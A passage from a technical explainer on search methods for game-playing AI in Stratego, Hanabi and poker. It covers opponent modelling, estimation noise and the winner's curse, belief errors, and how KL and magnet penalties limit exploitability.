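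This version did not overfit even with P_max set to 1. It gained little from only 100 or 1,000 observed games, but for P_max below 1 it also became only slightly more exploitable. It could also use self-play data. A simpler version that fully trusted the model after one observation still overfitted, so misleading frequencies estimated from a handful of observations were a problem in addition to the made-up replies in unobserved situations.

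A search that uses its own network as the opponent has a related problem. The network gives a reply to every move, but its replies to rare moves are the least reliable. Ataraxos puts a larger handicap on those moves, which has a roughly similar effect to lowering p where data are scarce.

These experiments were also easier than real play because the observers saw both players' cards after every game. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) finds that existing methods fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small two-player games. A player who never sees the opponent's hidden information can't simply count what the opponent does in each situation.

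### Agents that fit their training partners

Agents can become specialized to one another without anyone computing a best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* calls this joint-policy correlation and measures it by training the same pair of agents several times with different random seeds. Player 1 from each run then plays with player 2 from every run, for 100 episodes per pairing. If D is the average score of pairs that trained together and O is the average of pairs from separate runs, the proportional loss is

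(D − O) / D.

The 34.2% loss in laser tag came from the smallest of three maps. On the larger maps, where agents could see less of the game, the loss rose to over 60% on the middle map and 71.7% on the largest. Pairs that had trained together scored 20.15 points on the largest map, while pairs from separate runs scored 5.71. In the two games that needed little coordination, the losses were 0.3% and 2.2%.

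Training each agent against a mixture of earlier policies reduced the laser-tag losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%, so the specialization came largely from training with a single partner.

These percentages don't carry over to Stratego. The laser-tag score adds both players' points together, so it doesn't show who would win. The two agents were also separate networks, whereas the Ataraxos move network plays both sides. But the results suggest that a network's replies can be peculiar to its training run, so a search that plans against them may be planning against an unusual opponent. When Kubicek and colleagues tested search in large games, they always matched programs from different training seeds so that the search couldn't gain an advantage from having its opponent's network.

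### Why a one-step search is only a partial best response

A full best response to the network would plan a whole sequence of departures from it, but the search in Ataraxos revises only the next move and leaves the rest to the network. Even if it always chose the move with the highest average, it would take only one step toward a best response. Sokota and colleagues note that this is true of rollout searches in general.

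Suppose a trap needs two unusual moves. Playing both wins the game, worth 1, but playing only the first leaves the player at −0.1. If the network would play the second move only 5% of the time, the first move's average value in the rollouts is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045. The search therefore selects a quiet move worth 0, while a full best response plays both moves and wins.

But the program searches again on every turn. If it happens to play the first move, the next search will find the second. Over a game of several hundred moves, it can take every opportunity in which each step looks good by itself. In a game with only one decision, such as Matching Pennies, one step is the full best response.

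Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, show how much a repeated one-step search can win. Their Local Best Response player has access to the exact policy of the program it is testing. On each turn, it uses that policy to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, then looks one action ahead, assuming that nobody will bet after that.

The player won between 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand from four strong programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Those programs would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand by folding every hand. The top three entries in the competition had finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart, so playing one another had not revealed these weaknesses.

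The same player shows the limits of looking one step ahead. Against an opponent that always calls, a full best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, and earns about 50 big blinds per hand. The one-step player bet everything as soon as its chances passed 50% and won only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third betting round, it won 49. Against another program, when limited to the bet sizes that program had trained on, it lost 0.54 per hand, while a full best response would have won 0.09. Its assumption about the rest of the hand was too crude. Ataraxos's own network is a much better guide to later play, which makes its search more accurate against that network but no safer against others.

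### When exploiting an opponent makes sense

Playing safe can mean winning much less. In the 2007 poker tournament, the best response to A60 won about 23 times as much from it as the equilibrium player did. Johanson and Bowling point out that in two successive AAAI poker competitions, the winner of the event for total winnings had lost to some opponents but had won enough from the weakest to finish first.

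A best response is the right goal when the opponent is fixed and known, as it is for anyone attacking a frozen Go program. The same situation arises in training methods that build a population of policies by repeatedly finding good responses to the existing ones. In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) trained networks to play Connect4 against fixed opponents and gave the tree search access to those opponents' policies. With the same computing time, these networks became stronger against those opponents than networks trained with the standard method.

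Hernandez and colleagues used the opponent's policy only to suggest which replies the search should examine first, so with enough simulations the search could still discover better ones. They considered treating the modeled replies as fixed, but warned that this would make the resulting best responses "very brittle", especially if the model was imperfect.

When a player's model of the opponent is uncertain, the player can limit how much it risks. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm for repeated games, in which the player tracks its profit so far from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount.

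Li and Huang instead check each strategy before using it. Their program tracks how often the opponent takes each kind of action and treats a difference from equilibrium as real only once the statistical evidence is strong. It then computes restricted responses at several levels of p, calculates the exploitability of each, and plays only those below a fixed limit. If its model of the opponent is wrong, the program may miss out on profit, but its expected loss stays within the limit.

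In Leduc hold'em, with exploitability limited to 0.15 chips per hand, this method earned an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play against 24 flawed opponents. Exact best responses would have earned 1.169, but computing them requires complete knowledge of each opponent's strategy. The coin-flip mixture, which modeled opponents the same way but had no limit on exploitability, earned only 0.227. Much of the difficulty was gathering evidence. Of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, the program found enough evidence to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

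Against an opponent that deliberately played weakly and then switched to a best response, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

Calculating a strategy's exploitability took about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, which has only 288 information sets. Nobody can do this calculation for Stratego, so a Stratego program has to choose how far to depart from its network's policy without a measure of how exploitable each departure makes it.

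## Errors in the estimates: noise, unfamiliar positions and wrong beliefs

A search can choose badly even when the opponent plays exactly like the network it planned against, because its estimates of each move's value contain errors. These errors come from luck in the rollouts, the value network and wrong guesses about hidden information. A search that picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick moves whose errors are large and positive.

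### Why the best-looking move is overrated

Suppose Ataraxos has 25 legal moves, all worth 0, and runs 40 rollouts for each. If the rollout values have a standard deviation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, each move's average has a standard error of 0.2/√40, or about 0.032.

Each of the 25 averages is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of them is almost always too high. With 25 independent, normally distributed errors, the largest is typically 1.97 standard errors above zero. The move with the highest average therefore appears to be worth about 0.062, or three percentage points of expected score, although its true value is zero. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

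The bias is smaller when there are fewer legal moves, partly because Ataraxos divides a fixed 1,000 rollouts among them. With five legal moves, each gets 200 rollouts, and the highest-scoring move's average is too high by only 0.016.

Noise can also make the search miss the best move. If one of the 25 moves is really better than the rest by 0.05, a search that picks the move with the highest average will choose it only 37% of the time.

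Testing every move on the same sampled arrangements makes the comparison more accurate, because luck that affects all the moves equally cancels out. If this shared luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.1. The winner's bias falls to 0.031, and the search finds the better move 86% of the time. Matching this with independent samples would take four times as many rollouts.

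Evaluating every move on the same samples cannot remove luck that affects only one move. Suppose a move attacks a hidden piece that it has a 50% chance of beating, and the result of the battle changes the value by 0.4. Among 40 sampled arrangements, the share in which the attack succeeds is typically off by about eight percentage points. This shifts the move's average value by about 0.032 but doesn't affect the averages for moves elsewhere on the board.

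### SPARTA's validation check

SPARTA, the Hanabi search described in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019), also tries every action on the same sampled cards. It runs at least 100 rollouts per action, then stops testing actions that are clearly behind. As a further defense against errors in the estimates, it plays the base policy's action unless the best action's estimated score is more than 0.05 points higher, in a game with a maximum of 25. Together, the early stopping and the threshold cut the number of rollouts about tenfold.

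The 0.05 threshold, which later papers call a validation check, stops the search from switching between nearly equal actions by chance, but only if the noise is well below 0.05. If the difference between two actions' scores has a standard deviation of one point per rollout, the typical error is 0.1 after 100 rollouts, twice the threshold, and 0.01 after 10,000.

Lerer and colleagues also prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than

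2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of rollouts per decision. The formula shows how slowly noise shrinks, but the guarantee is very weak in practice. With 60 turns, a 25-point range, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts, it allows a loss of 600 points. The real results were far better. When one of two players searched, the average score of the strongest base policy rose from 24.08 to 24.53, and the share of perfect games rose from 56% to 71%.

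In their work on update equivalence, Sokota and colleagues say that the check can take a lot of computation and usually fails, so SPARTA plays the move chosen by its search on only a handful of turns. The check also calculates the gain using the same simulated partner and beliefs as the search, so an error in either can produce a false gain that easily passes the check.

### Positions that self-play seldom reached

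More rollouts do not correct a value network that makes the same mistake every time. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, point out that their training method improves value estimates only for the kinds of positions in its training data. To include more kinds of positions, their Connect Four program plays random moves 30% of the time during self-play.

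A network's mistake can keep search away from the positions that would correct it. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess in which the usual tree search avoids a slightly tricky position that the network badly misjudges. Self-play then produces no games from that position, so training can't correct the mistake. The paper's alternative search is designed to reach such positions.

The problem can be measured in Connect Four because a solver can find the best moves in any position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared an AlphaZero-style program's moves with the solver's. In 60 of its own self-play games, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time. From positions produced by random moves, it did so in only 33 of 56 cases (59%).

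The second figure has a standard error of nearly seven points, so the 20-point drop is probably not just luck. But the random positions may have been harder as well as less familiar, and the test measured move choices rather than value estimates. The same program design also did worse from random positions in Chomp, a game of taking squares from a grid. Its success rate fell from 61% to 50% on one board size and from 47% to 40% on another, with about 35 random positions tested on each board size.

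*PokaiTrainer* (2026), which describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles, measures value errors directly. In one test, a search had established a narrow range containing the true value of each of 33 late-game positions, and 79% of the worst-calibrated network's estimates fell outside that range. Another test used pairs of positions that differed in one fact, such as which side was faster, so that one was a certain win and the other a certain loss. Most versions of the network rated the wins only 0.05 to 0.14 higher on average. These tests show how large value errors can be, but they do not show that unfamiliarity caused them.

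Search corrected many of these errors when the end of the game was near. With a modest budget, it put all 33 values in the right range, whichever network it used. A search that looked only one step ahead passed on the network's errors, and its errors had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.86 with the network's.

Value errors are probably largest after rare moves, which is a danger for a search like the one in Ataraxos. Suppose a position has five moves that the network often plays and 20 that it rarely plays, and the rare ones are all worse by 0.05. If the value errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 for every move, a search that takes the highest estimate will almost never choose a rare move. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for the rare moves and still 0.01 for the others, the search will choose a rare move about nine times in ten, even with unlimited rollouts.

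Real rollouts reduce this problem somewhat because they end in many different positions, and errors that vary between those positions partly cancel out. An error remains if it comes from something all the positions share, such as an unusual exchange of pieces on the first move.

### Beliefs that no longer match the play

Hanabi players have to work out which cards they hold from their partners' actions, so the meaning of a hint depends on when the partner would give it.

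Suppose the base policy gives a certain hint 80% of the time when a player's newest card is playable and 5% of the time when it is not. If 30% of new cards are playable, the chance that a hinted card is playable is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 87%.

Now suppose the partner searches before each turn and finds other uses for the hint, giving it 40% of the time when the card is not playable. The true chance that a hinted card is playable is then 46%. A player who still relies on the base policy will play the card with great confidence and be wrong more than half the time.

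This is why the simplest version of SPARTA lets only one player search. The others follow the base policy, so the searching player can work out exactly which hands are consistent with their actions. Lerer and colleagues report that SPARTA performs poorly when several players search independently.

One solution is for all the players to run the same search with the same random numbers. To learn what a partner's action means, each player repeats the partner's search for every hand the partner might be looking at. There can be nearly 10 million possible hands, so the players postpone or skip searches that would take too much computation to repeat. With one base policy, the score was 24.21 when a single player searched and 24.48 when all of them did, but the joint search took about 1,000 times as many rollouts.

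Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, instead update a learned belief model during the game. After each action, their method does the following:

1. Sample possible hidden states from the current belief model.
2. Move each state forward one step, using the policy that the players actually used, including any changes from search.
3. Record what the players would observe in each resulting state.
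4. Train the belief model further on these pairs of observations and hidden states, and use it for the next decision.

Belief fine-tuning trains the belief model further on the current situation before each decision, which took 10,000 training steps per decision in the experiments. The belief error was measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the true cards a higher probability. When both players searched, fine-tuning reduced the error per card from 1.81 to 1.62. When both followed the base policy, it reduced the error from 1.67 to 1.58, even though the model had been trained on games played that way. So roughly half of the improvement with two searching players may have come from extra training on the current situation rather than from correcting a mismatch between the training games and the actual play.

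The effect on the scores was larger. The searches in this comparison used RL Search, a method from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) that trains the policy further before each move. Both players searched:

| Hanabi version | Base policy | Original belief model | Fine-tuned beliefs | Exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 hints | 24.23 | 24.35 | 24.58 | 24.62 |
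| 5 cards, 2 hints | 22.99 | 23.35 | 23.69 | 23.76 |
| 7 cards, 4 hints | 23.67 | 23.71 | 24.18 | – |

(Exact beliefs are too expensive to compute with seven cards.)

In the five-card games, search with the original belief model lost half or more of its possible gain, and fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. In the seven-card game, two searching players with the original belief model scored 23.71, while a single searching player with the same kind of model scored 24.14. Adding a second search lowered the score because neither player's actions still had their usual meaning.

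The problem was not visible in the search's own estimates. Sokota, Hu and colleagues calculated each search's apparent improvement over the base policy under its own beliefs. With the original belief model, the search greatly overestimated its improvement throughout the game. With the fine-tuned model, the estimates were mostly close to those from exact beliefs, but somewhat too high near the end.

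Another way to keep beliefs accurate is to change the policy only slightly. In the update-equivalence experiments, both players searched with a KL penalty and neither adjusted the belief model. They scored 24.62 in the normal game, matching the best search with exact beliefs, and took two seconds per move instead of three minutes. In the seven-card game they scored 24.28, compared with 24.18 for fine-tuning. The base policies were different but about equally strong.

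The Hanabi version of Ataraxos works the same way. In five-player games, Sokota and colleagues found that the average score rose from 23.49 with no players searching to 24.01 with one and 24.41 with all five. Each additional searcher helped less than the last, and the fifth added only 0.017 points, little more than the margin of error. Worsening beliefs could explain part of the shrinking gains, but so could the difficulty of improving a score already close to the maximum of 25.

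In Stratego, beliefs about hidden pieces can be wrong from the first move because people arrange their pieces differently from Ataraxos. Players noticed that Ataraxos is more likely than humans to put strong pieces at or near the front, Bombs in the two rows nearest the opponent and the Flag in a back corner. A belief network trained only on Ataraxos's games will probably expect such arrangements too often from a human. Search can still help when beliefs are inaccurate, since even a search with uniform beliefs had a higher rating than the policy network alone.

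### Telling the errors apart

All of these errors can make a search weaker, so a low rating alone does not identify the cause. A better experiment would use an opponent whose policy the researchers can copy, such as a network from a separate training run, and change one part of the search at a time:

| Possible error | Change to the search |
|---|---|
| Noise | More rollouts per move |
| Bad value estimates | Rollouts that continue to the end of the game |
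| Wrong beliefs | A belief model trained on this opponent's games |
| Wrong replies | This opponent's own policy choosing its moves in the rollouts |

The change that most improves results against this opponent suggests which error is largest, although the errors can interact. For example, playing every rollout to the end removes the value network's mistakes but adds noise. Final results of +1 and −1 can have a standard deviation of about 1, five times the 0.2 assumed earlier, so the same precision would take 25 times as many rollouts.

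A program can also test for the winner's curse with little computation and no opponent. After the search chooses a move, the program estimates that move's value again with fresh samples. In the example with 25 equal moves and independent samples, the first estimate averages 0.062 and the second averages 0, so the winner's curse inflates the first estimate by 0.062 on average. If the second estimate is still high but the move does badly in real games, something else must be the cause.

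Repeating the Stratego test with more rollouts would help show how much of the collapse noise caused, because more rollouts reduce noise but cannot correct wrong replies. If the search without a network penalty used 25,000 rollouts instead of 1,000, the typical error in each average would fall from 0.032 to 0.006. With the multiplier of 500, errors of that size would change a move's odds by a factor of about 24 instead of several million. Each move would take about half a minute. If the rating rose far above 1733, that would mean noise had caused much of the collapse. If it hardly changed, the cause would more likely be the network's replies, its value estimates or its beliefs.

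## The penalty for leaving the base policy: what it guarantees and how strong to make it

Noise, bad value estimates, wrong beliefs and odd replies all cause errors in q, the average result of each move's rollouts. A penalty for leaving the base policy doesn't correct these errors, but it limits how far the search can act on q. This reduces the damage from every kind of error, including kinds nobody has identified, and also reduces the benefit when q is right.

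### How the penalty changes the policy

Without its magnet term, the Ataraxos search would look for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a) q(a) − β D(π‖π_θ),

where π_θ is the base policy, D is the KL divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(a) = π_θ(a) exp(q(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_θ(b) exp(q(b)/β).

The search multiplies each base probability by exp(q/β), then divides by Z so that the results add up to 1.

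To check this, rearrange the solution as q(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_θ(a)) + β ln Z and put that into the objective. The base policy cancels, which leaves

β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest (zero) when π equals π*.

When β is very large, exp(q/β) is close to 1 for every move and the search plays the base policy. When β is very small, nearly all the probability goes to the move with the highest q, as in a search with no penalty. Moves with equal q keep their relative probabilities from the base policy at any positive β. In the Matching Pennies example, heads and tails had equal averages, so an unpenalized search could return "always heads", but any positive β would have kept the player at equilibrium.

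For large β, the solution is approximately π_θ(a) × [1 + (q(a) − q̄)/β], where q̄ is the base policy's average q. Suppose u(a) is the true value of each move against some other opponent. The search then changes the player's expected result against that opponent by about

Cov(q, u) / β,

where the covariance weights each move by its base probability. A cautious search therefore helps against any opponent for whom q is broadly right about the moves the base policy usually plays. An error on a rare move has to be large to outweigh the rest.

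The three-move Stratego example has such an error. The network plays the bluff, C, only 1% of the time. The rollouts estimate its value at 0.12, but it is worth −0.30 against opponents who see through it. The covariance is slightly negative, so even a very strong penalty leaves a small loss. If C were worth −0.20 instead, a strong enough penalty would turn the loss into a gain.

### The most a penalized search can lose at one decision

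The search could always keep the base policy and pay no penalty. Since π* maximizes the penalized score, it must do at least as well as that:

Σ π*(a) q(a) − β D(π*‖π_θ) ≥ Σ π_θ(a) q(a).

Let G be the apparent gain, the amount by which π* beats the base policy according to q. Rearranging gives

D(π*‖π_θ) ≤ G/β.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on the change in probabilities: Σ |π*(a) − π_θ(a)| ≤ √(2D). If results run from −1 to +1, the worst that can happen is that every move that gained probability is a certain loss and every move that lost probability was a certain win. So, against any opponent,

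loss ≤ Σ |π*(a) − π_θ(a)| ≤ √(2G/β).

This loss is measured relative to following the base policy at that decision, with the base policy choosing the player's later moves. The argument holds regardless of how accurate q is.

For the three-move example, still without a magnet, the numbers are:

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Apparent gain | Limit on the loss | Actual loss against others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
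| 0.2 | 71.9%, 27.0%, 1.1% | 0.0004 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 83.9%, 12.8%, 3.3% | 0.0037 | 0.61 | 0.0058 |
| 0.002 | 0.3%, 0.0%, 99.7% | 0.0255 | 5.05 | 0.389 |

The limit is very loose. At β = 0.02 it is about 100 times the actual loss, and at β = 0.002 it exceeds 2, the largest possible loss. It becomes useless once the apparent gain reaches 2β.

This looseness comes mostly from assuming that all the probability that moves goes from a certain win to a certain loss, when real alternatives usually differ by much less. The algebra adds little. At β = 0.02 the probabilities change by a total of 0.32, so an opponent could in principle cause a loss that large, which is about half the limit. The exact relation is G = β[D(π*‖π_θ) + D(π_θ‖π*)], and applying Pinsker's inequality to both divergences lowers the limit to √(G/β), or 0.43.

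If the program searches on every turn, the limits add up. Even at β = 0.2, about 30 decisions like this one would bring the total to 2. The inequality shows why a penalty works against every kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee that a Stratego program is safe over a game of several hundred moves.

### Search as one more training step

Sokota and colleagues also justify penalized search by treating it as one more step of training. They call a search and a training algorithm update-equivalent if, from any policy and in any situation, the search plays with the same probabilities that the training algorithm would reach after its next update. Any proof about the training update then applies to the search too, once the search has enough rollouts to estimate q accurately.

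Training has to update the policy for every situation, but the search computes the update only for the one that has come up. Earlier methods for games with hidden information also had to work out what the player would do with every other hand it might hold. This is feasible in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but not in Stratego.

The update π_θ exp(q/β) is mirror descent, a standard optimization method, with a step size of 1/β, so a weaker penalty means a larger step. Sokota and colleagues call search that applies this update mirror descent search, and they prove an improvement theorem for cooperative games, in which all players share one score. Suppose the joint policy gives every action some probability, and all players apply the update at every decision point. Then for any sufficiently small step size, the expected score does not fall, and it rises unless the update leaves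 the policy unchanged.

The proof treats the expected score as a smooth function of the policy. The update always starts in a direction that increases the score, and a smaller step size changes the policy less. If the step is small enough, the score is still rising when the update ends. The theorem does not specify how small the step must be.

A two-player game shows why the condition is necessary. Two players each choose red or blue without communicating, and they score 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. Both currently choose red 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.48. If the other player keeps favoring red, blue has an expected score of 0.6 and red 0.4, so each player shifts toward blue. With a step size of 2, both end up choosing blue about 50% of the time and the score rises to 0.50, the maximum when both use the same probabilities. With a step size of 20, both choose blue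 97% of the time and the score falls to 0.05. Any step size above about 4 lowers the score below the original 0.48.

In seven-card Hanabi, the average score also rose and then fell as Sokota and colleagues increased the step size. Small steps left too many of the base policy's mistakes in place. With very large steps, the players' actions no longer had the meanings the belief model assumed, and search could do more harm than good.

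For their main Hanabi results, they used a step size of 20, which is a β of 0.05 points in a game with a maximum score of 25. They then played the most probable move of the updated policy instead of sampling from it. A move that the base policy plays a tenth as often as its favorite replaces that favorite only if its estimated value is more than ln(10)/20, or about 0.115 points, higher. The theorem does not strictly cover this version, because always playing the top move is not a small change to a base policy that randomizes.

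### Why adversarial games need a magnet

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the players have no shared score to increase. Their updates can cycle indefinitely, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Smaller steps slow the cycle but don't end it.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, damp the cycles with a second penalty, which pulls toward a fixed magnet policy. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, is the update that Ataraxos uses. They prove that if α is the strength of the magnet, L the largest payoff in the game and s the step size, then repeated updates by both players converge whenever

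s ≤ α/L².

Each update divides the upper bound on the remaining divergence from the target by 1 + αs, where α is the magnet strength and s is the step size. With payoffs of ±1 and a magnet strength of 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 0.1, and halving the bound takes about 70 updates. With a magnet strength of 0.01, the largest allowed step size is 0.01, and halving the bound takes about 6,900 updates.

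The target is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its score plus a bonus for staying close to the magnet. This differs slightly from a Nash equilibrium. In the Matching Pennies game with a uniform magnet of strength 0.1, the first player would choose heads 64% of the time instead of 67%, which gives it an exploitability of 0.026. Weakening the magnet over time should remove this error, and it does in small games. But *NashDreamer* (2026), which describes a training method for games with hidden information, reports no known proof that magnetic mirror descent still converges when the magnet changes or weakens.

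The convergence theorem doesn't cover the searches that programs run. It applies to policies written as a single object for the whole game, while a search updates one decision at a time. The support for updating decisions separately comes from experiments in small games, where the updates also converged. The searches also take much larger steps than the theorem allows. Ataraxos's Stratego search uses a step size of 50, while the theorem would allow at most 0.002 with its magnet.

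So the case for magnetic search in adversarial games has to rest on tests. Sokota and colleagues ran one in 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Their base policy picked moves at random. For each player under test, they trained a neural network for 10 million steps to beat it, and used that opponent's results as a measure of exploitability on a scale from 0 to 100:

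| Player | Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 74 | 78 |
| Random play with magnetic search | 50 | 50 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 1 million training steps | 34 | 37 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, 10 million training steps | 20 | 15 |

The search made the player much harder to exploit, even though its rollouts simulated an opponent who moved at random and it used only ten guesses at the hidden information. The figures are approximate because a stronger trained opponent might have found more weaknesses. Random play is also easy to improve. With a better base policy, trained for a million steps, results against particular opponents tended to improve, but the experiment did not measure exploitability.

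### Solving further with a fixed magnet

A program could keep updating its policy during a search until the policy settles, instead of stopping after one step. Kubicek and colleagues prove that a fixed magnet policy still limits the change. In their setting, two players solve a whole game with a penalty of strength η for leaving the magnet policy. The magnet policy's exploitability, ε, is the sum of what a best-responding opponent could gain against each player.

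Their Theorem 2 limits how far the solution can be from the magnet. If D₁ and D₂ are the two players' KL divergences from their magnet policies, then

D₁ + D₂ ≤ ε/η.

The reasoning resembles the one-decision argument above. The players leave the magnet only if they gain more than the penalty costs them, and ε limits what they can gain. Theorem 3 applies Pinsker's inequality to the result:

exploitability of the solution ≤ ε + ‖R‖ √(4ε/η),

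where ‖R‖ is the largest payoff in the game.

If payoffs are ±1, ε is 0.02 and η is 0.2, the limit on exploitability is 0.02 + √0.4, or about 0.65. The maximum exploitability in rock-paper-scissors, counting both players, is 2. So a nearly perfect policy could become fairly exploitable without violating the theorem. Because of the square root, reducing ε to a hundredth reduces the second term only to a tenth, from 0.63 to 0.063. If ε is zero, the policy cannot get worse.

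Kubicek and colleagues saw nearly optimal policies drift to an exploitable best response when the magnet moved along with them, but stay near equilibrium when the magnet was fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, weaker fixed magnets let the policy get closer to a best response.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move a third of the time searches against an opponent model that plays paper 34% of the time and rock and scissors 33% each. Scissors then scores +0.01 on average, paper 0 and rock −0.01.

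| Fixed penalty | Probability of scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.017 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 0.99 |

A moving magnet limits how fast the policy drifts from the base policy, but not how far. Each time the magnet moves to the latest solution, the next solution multiplies the probabilities by exp(q/η) again. After k rounds the total factor is exp(kq/η), the same as a single round with a penalty of η/k. With a penalty of 0.2, ten rounds have the same effect as a single round at 0.02, and a hundred rounds the same effect as one at 0.002.

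The same example shows a gap in the theorems. During a game, a program solves only a subgame that starts from the current situation, usually with a fixed belief about what the opponent has done so far. Within that subgame, the player who chooses scissors 99% of the time is nearly perfect, since it earns 0.0099 of a possible 0.01. But in the full game, an opponent can switch to rock and win almost every round.

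Kubicek and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3 limits exploitability only within the subgame. Exploitability in the full game can exceed that limit when the player uses the new policy in one part of the game and the base policy elsewhere. They expect less trouble in practice if the base policy is strong, because changing it would then gain little in each subgame and the penalty would outweigh most changes. This is an advantage over an unpenalized best response, which goes to an extreme however small the gain, but it depends on the penalty being large compared with the errors in q. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an error of 0.01 did serious damage at β = 0.02.

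### The pull inside AlphaZero's tree search

AlphaZero's search has no explicit penalty, but it has a similar pull toward its policy network. At each step, it explores the move with the highest value of

q(a) + c π_θ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) is how often it has explored that move, N is the total for all moves and c is a constant. Exploring a move lowers its bonus, so over time the scores of the different moves become roughly equal. If y(a) is a move's share of the visits, this means that

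q(a) + λ π_θ(a)/y(a) is about the same for every move,

with λ close to c/√N. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that this is the condition for maximizing

Σ y(a) q(a) − λ D(π_θ‖y).

AlphaZero chooses its moves according to those visit shares, so it approximately solves the same kind of penalized problem as Ataraxos. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* uses the constant c to control how closely a search follows a network trained on human games.

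The penalty weakens as the search runs more simulations. In Grill and colleagues' version, its weight is λ = c√N / (N + A), where N is the number of simulations, A is the number of legal moves and c is a constant. With 30 legal moves and c = 1, λ is 0.077 after 100 simulations, 0.010 after 10,000 and 0.001 after a million.

The divergence also has its arguments in the opposite order from Ataraxos's, which weakens the pull toward the base policy for rare moves. In the three-move example with λ = 0.02, the bluff C would get 19% of the probability, compared with 3.3% under a penalty of the same strength in Ataraxos's order.

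Chess programs can safely weaken the penalty in proportion to 1/√N because their tree search also improves the opponent's replies as it grows, which makes q more reliable for moves that the network rarely plays. A plain rollout search never improves those replies, so if it weakened the penalty at the same rate, it would eventually rely on them completely.

### What a strong penalty costs

A strong penalty preserves the base policy's mistakes as well as its strengths. Suppose the network plays a losing move 99% of the time and the winning move 1%. The search plays the two equally often only when the winning move's q exceeds the losing move's by β ln 99. That gap is 0.09 at β = 0.02 and 0.92 at β = 0.2, which is almost the difference between a draw and a win. If the true difference is 0.5, the search at β = 0.2 still plays the losing move about 89% of the time.

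More computation does not remove this limit. Even with unlimited rollouts, the search at β = 0.02 gains only 0.0037 against the network in the three-move example, because exact averages lead to the same single update. Sokota and colleagues list this as a weakness of Ataraxos, saying that the improvement from its search is "ultimately bounded" because the search imitates one training step.

Kubicek and colleagues compared Ataraxos's one-step method with searches that keep training until time runs out, and gave the opponents the same amount of extra computing time to train their base policies. In Battleship, the one-step method helped only slightly, while the searches that kept training won over 80% of their games. All the longer searches also beat the one-step method in a large version of the card game Goofspiel. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's single update.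 But their listed settings don't include a step size for it, so a step that was too small might explain part of the difference.

Even the longer searches with a fixed magnet can't improve much on the base policy, because Theorem 2 limits improvements as well as mistakes. Moving the magnet would remove the limit on improvements, but also the protection against mistakes.

### Choosing the strength

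The right strength depends on how often the base policy's replies mislead the search, which the search can't determine from its own rollouts. Suppose one position in 20 is like the three-move example and the rest are the same but without the bluff. The average gain per position, in thousandths of a point, would be:

| β | Against the network | Against others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.05 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
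| 0.02 | +3.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.01 | +4.9 | +3.2 |
| 0.005 | +6.1 | −2.8 |
| 0.002 | +6.8 | −13.9 |

Against the network, a weaker penalty is always better. This is true whenever q is exact, because the penalty can then only keep the search from moves that beat the simulated opponent. A team that tuned β by playing against its own base policy would therefore keep lowering it. Against other opponents, the best β in the table is 0.01, and halving it turns the gain into a loss.

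Making the penalty too weak does much more harm than making it too strong. A penalty twice as strong as the best one loses about an eighth of the gain from search, while a penalty half as strong makes the program worse than it would be without search. The Stratego ratings show a similar pattern. Raising β from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced the rating by 58 Elo points, which is within the margin of error, while lowering β to zero reduced it by 485, although noise may have contributed to that drop.

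A team should therefore tune the penalty against opponents that did not come from the same training run, and choose a somewhat stronger penalty than the one that works best in those tests, because new opponents may find bad moves that the test opponents missed.

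## Searches that let the opponent choose

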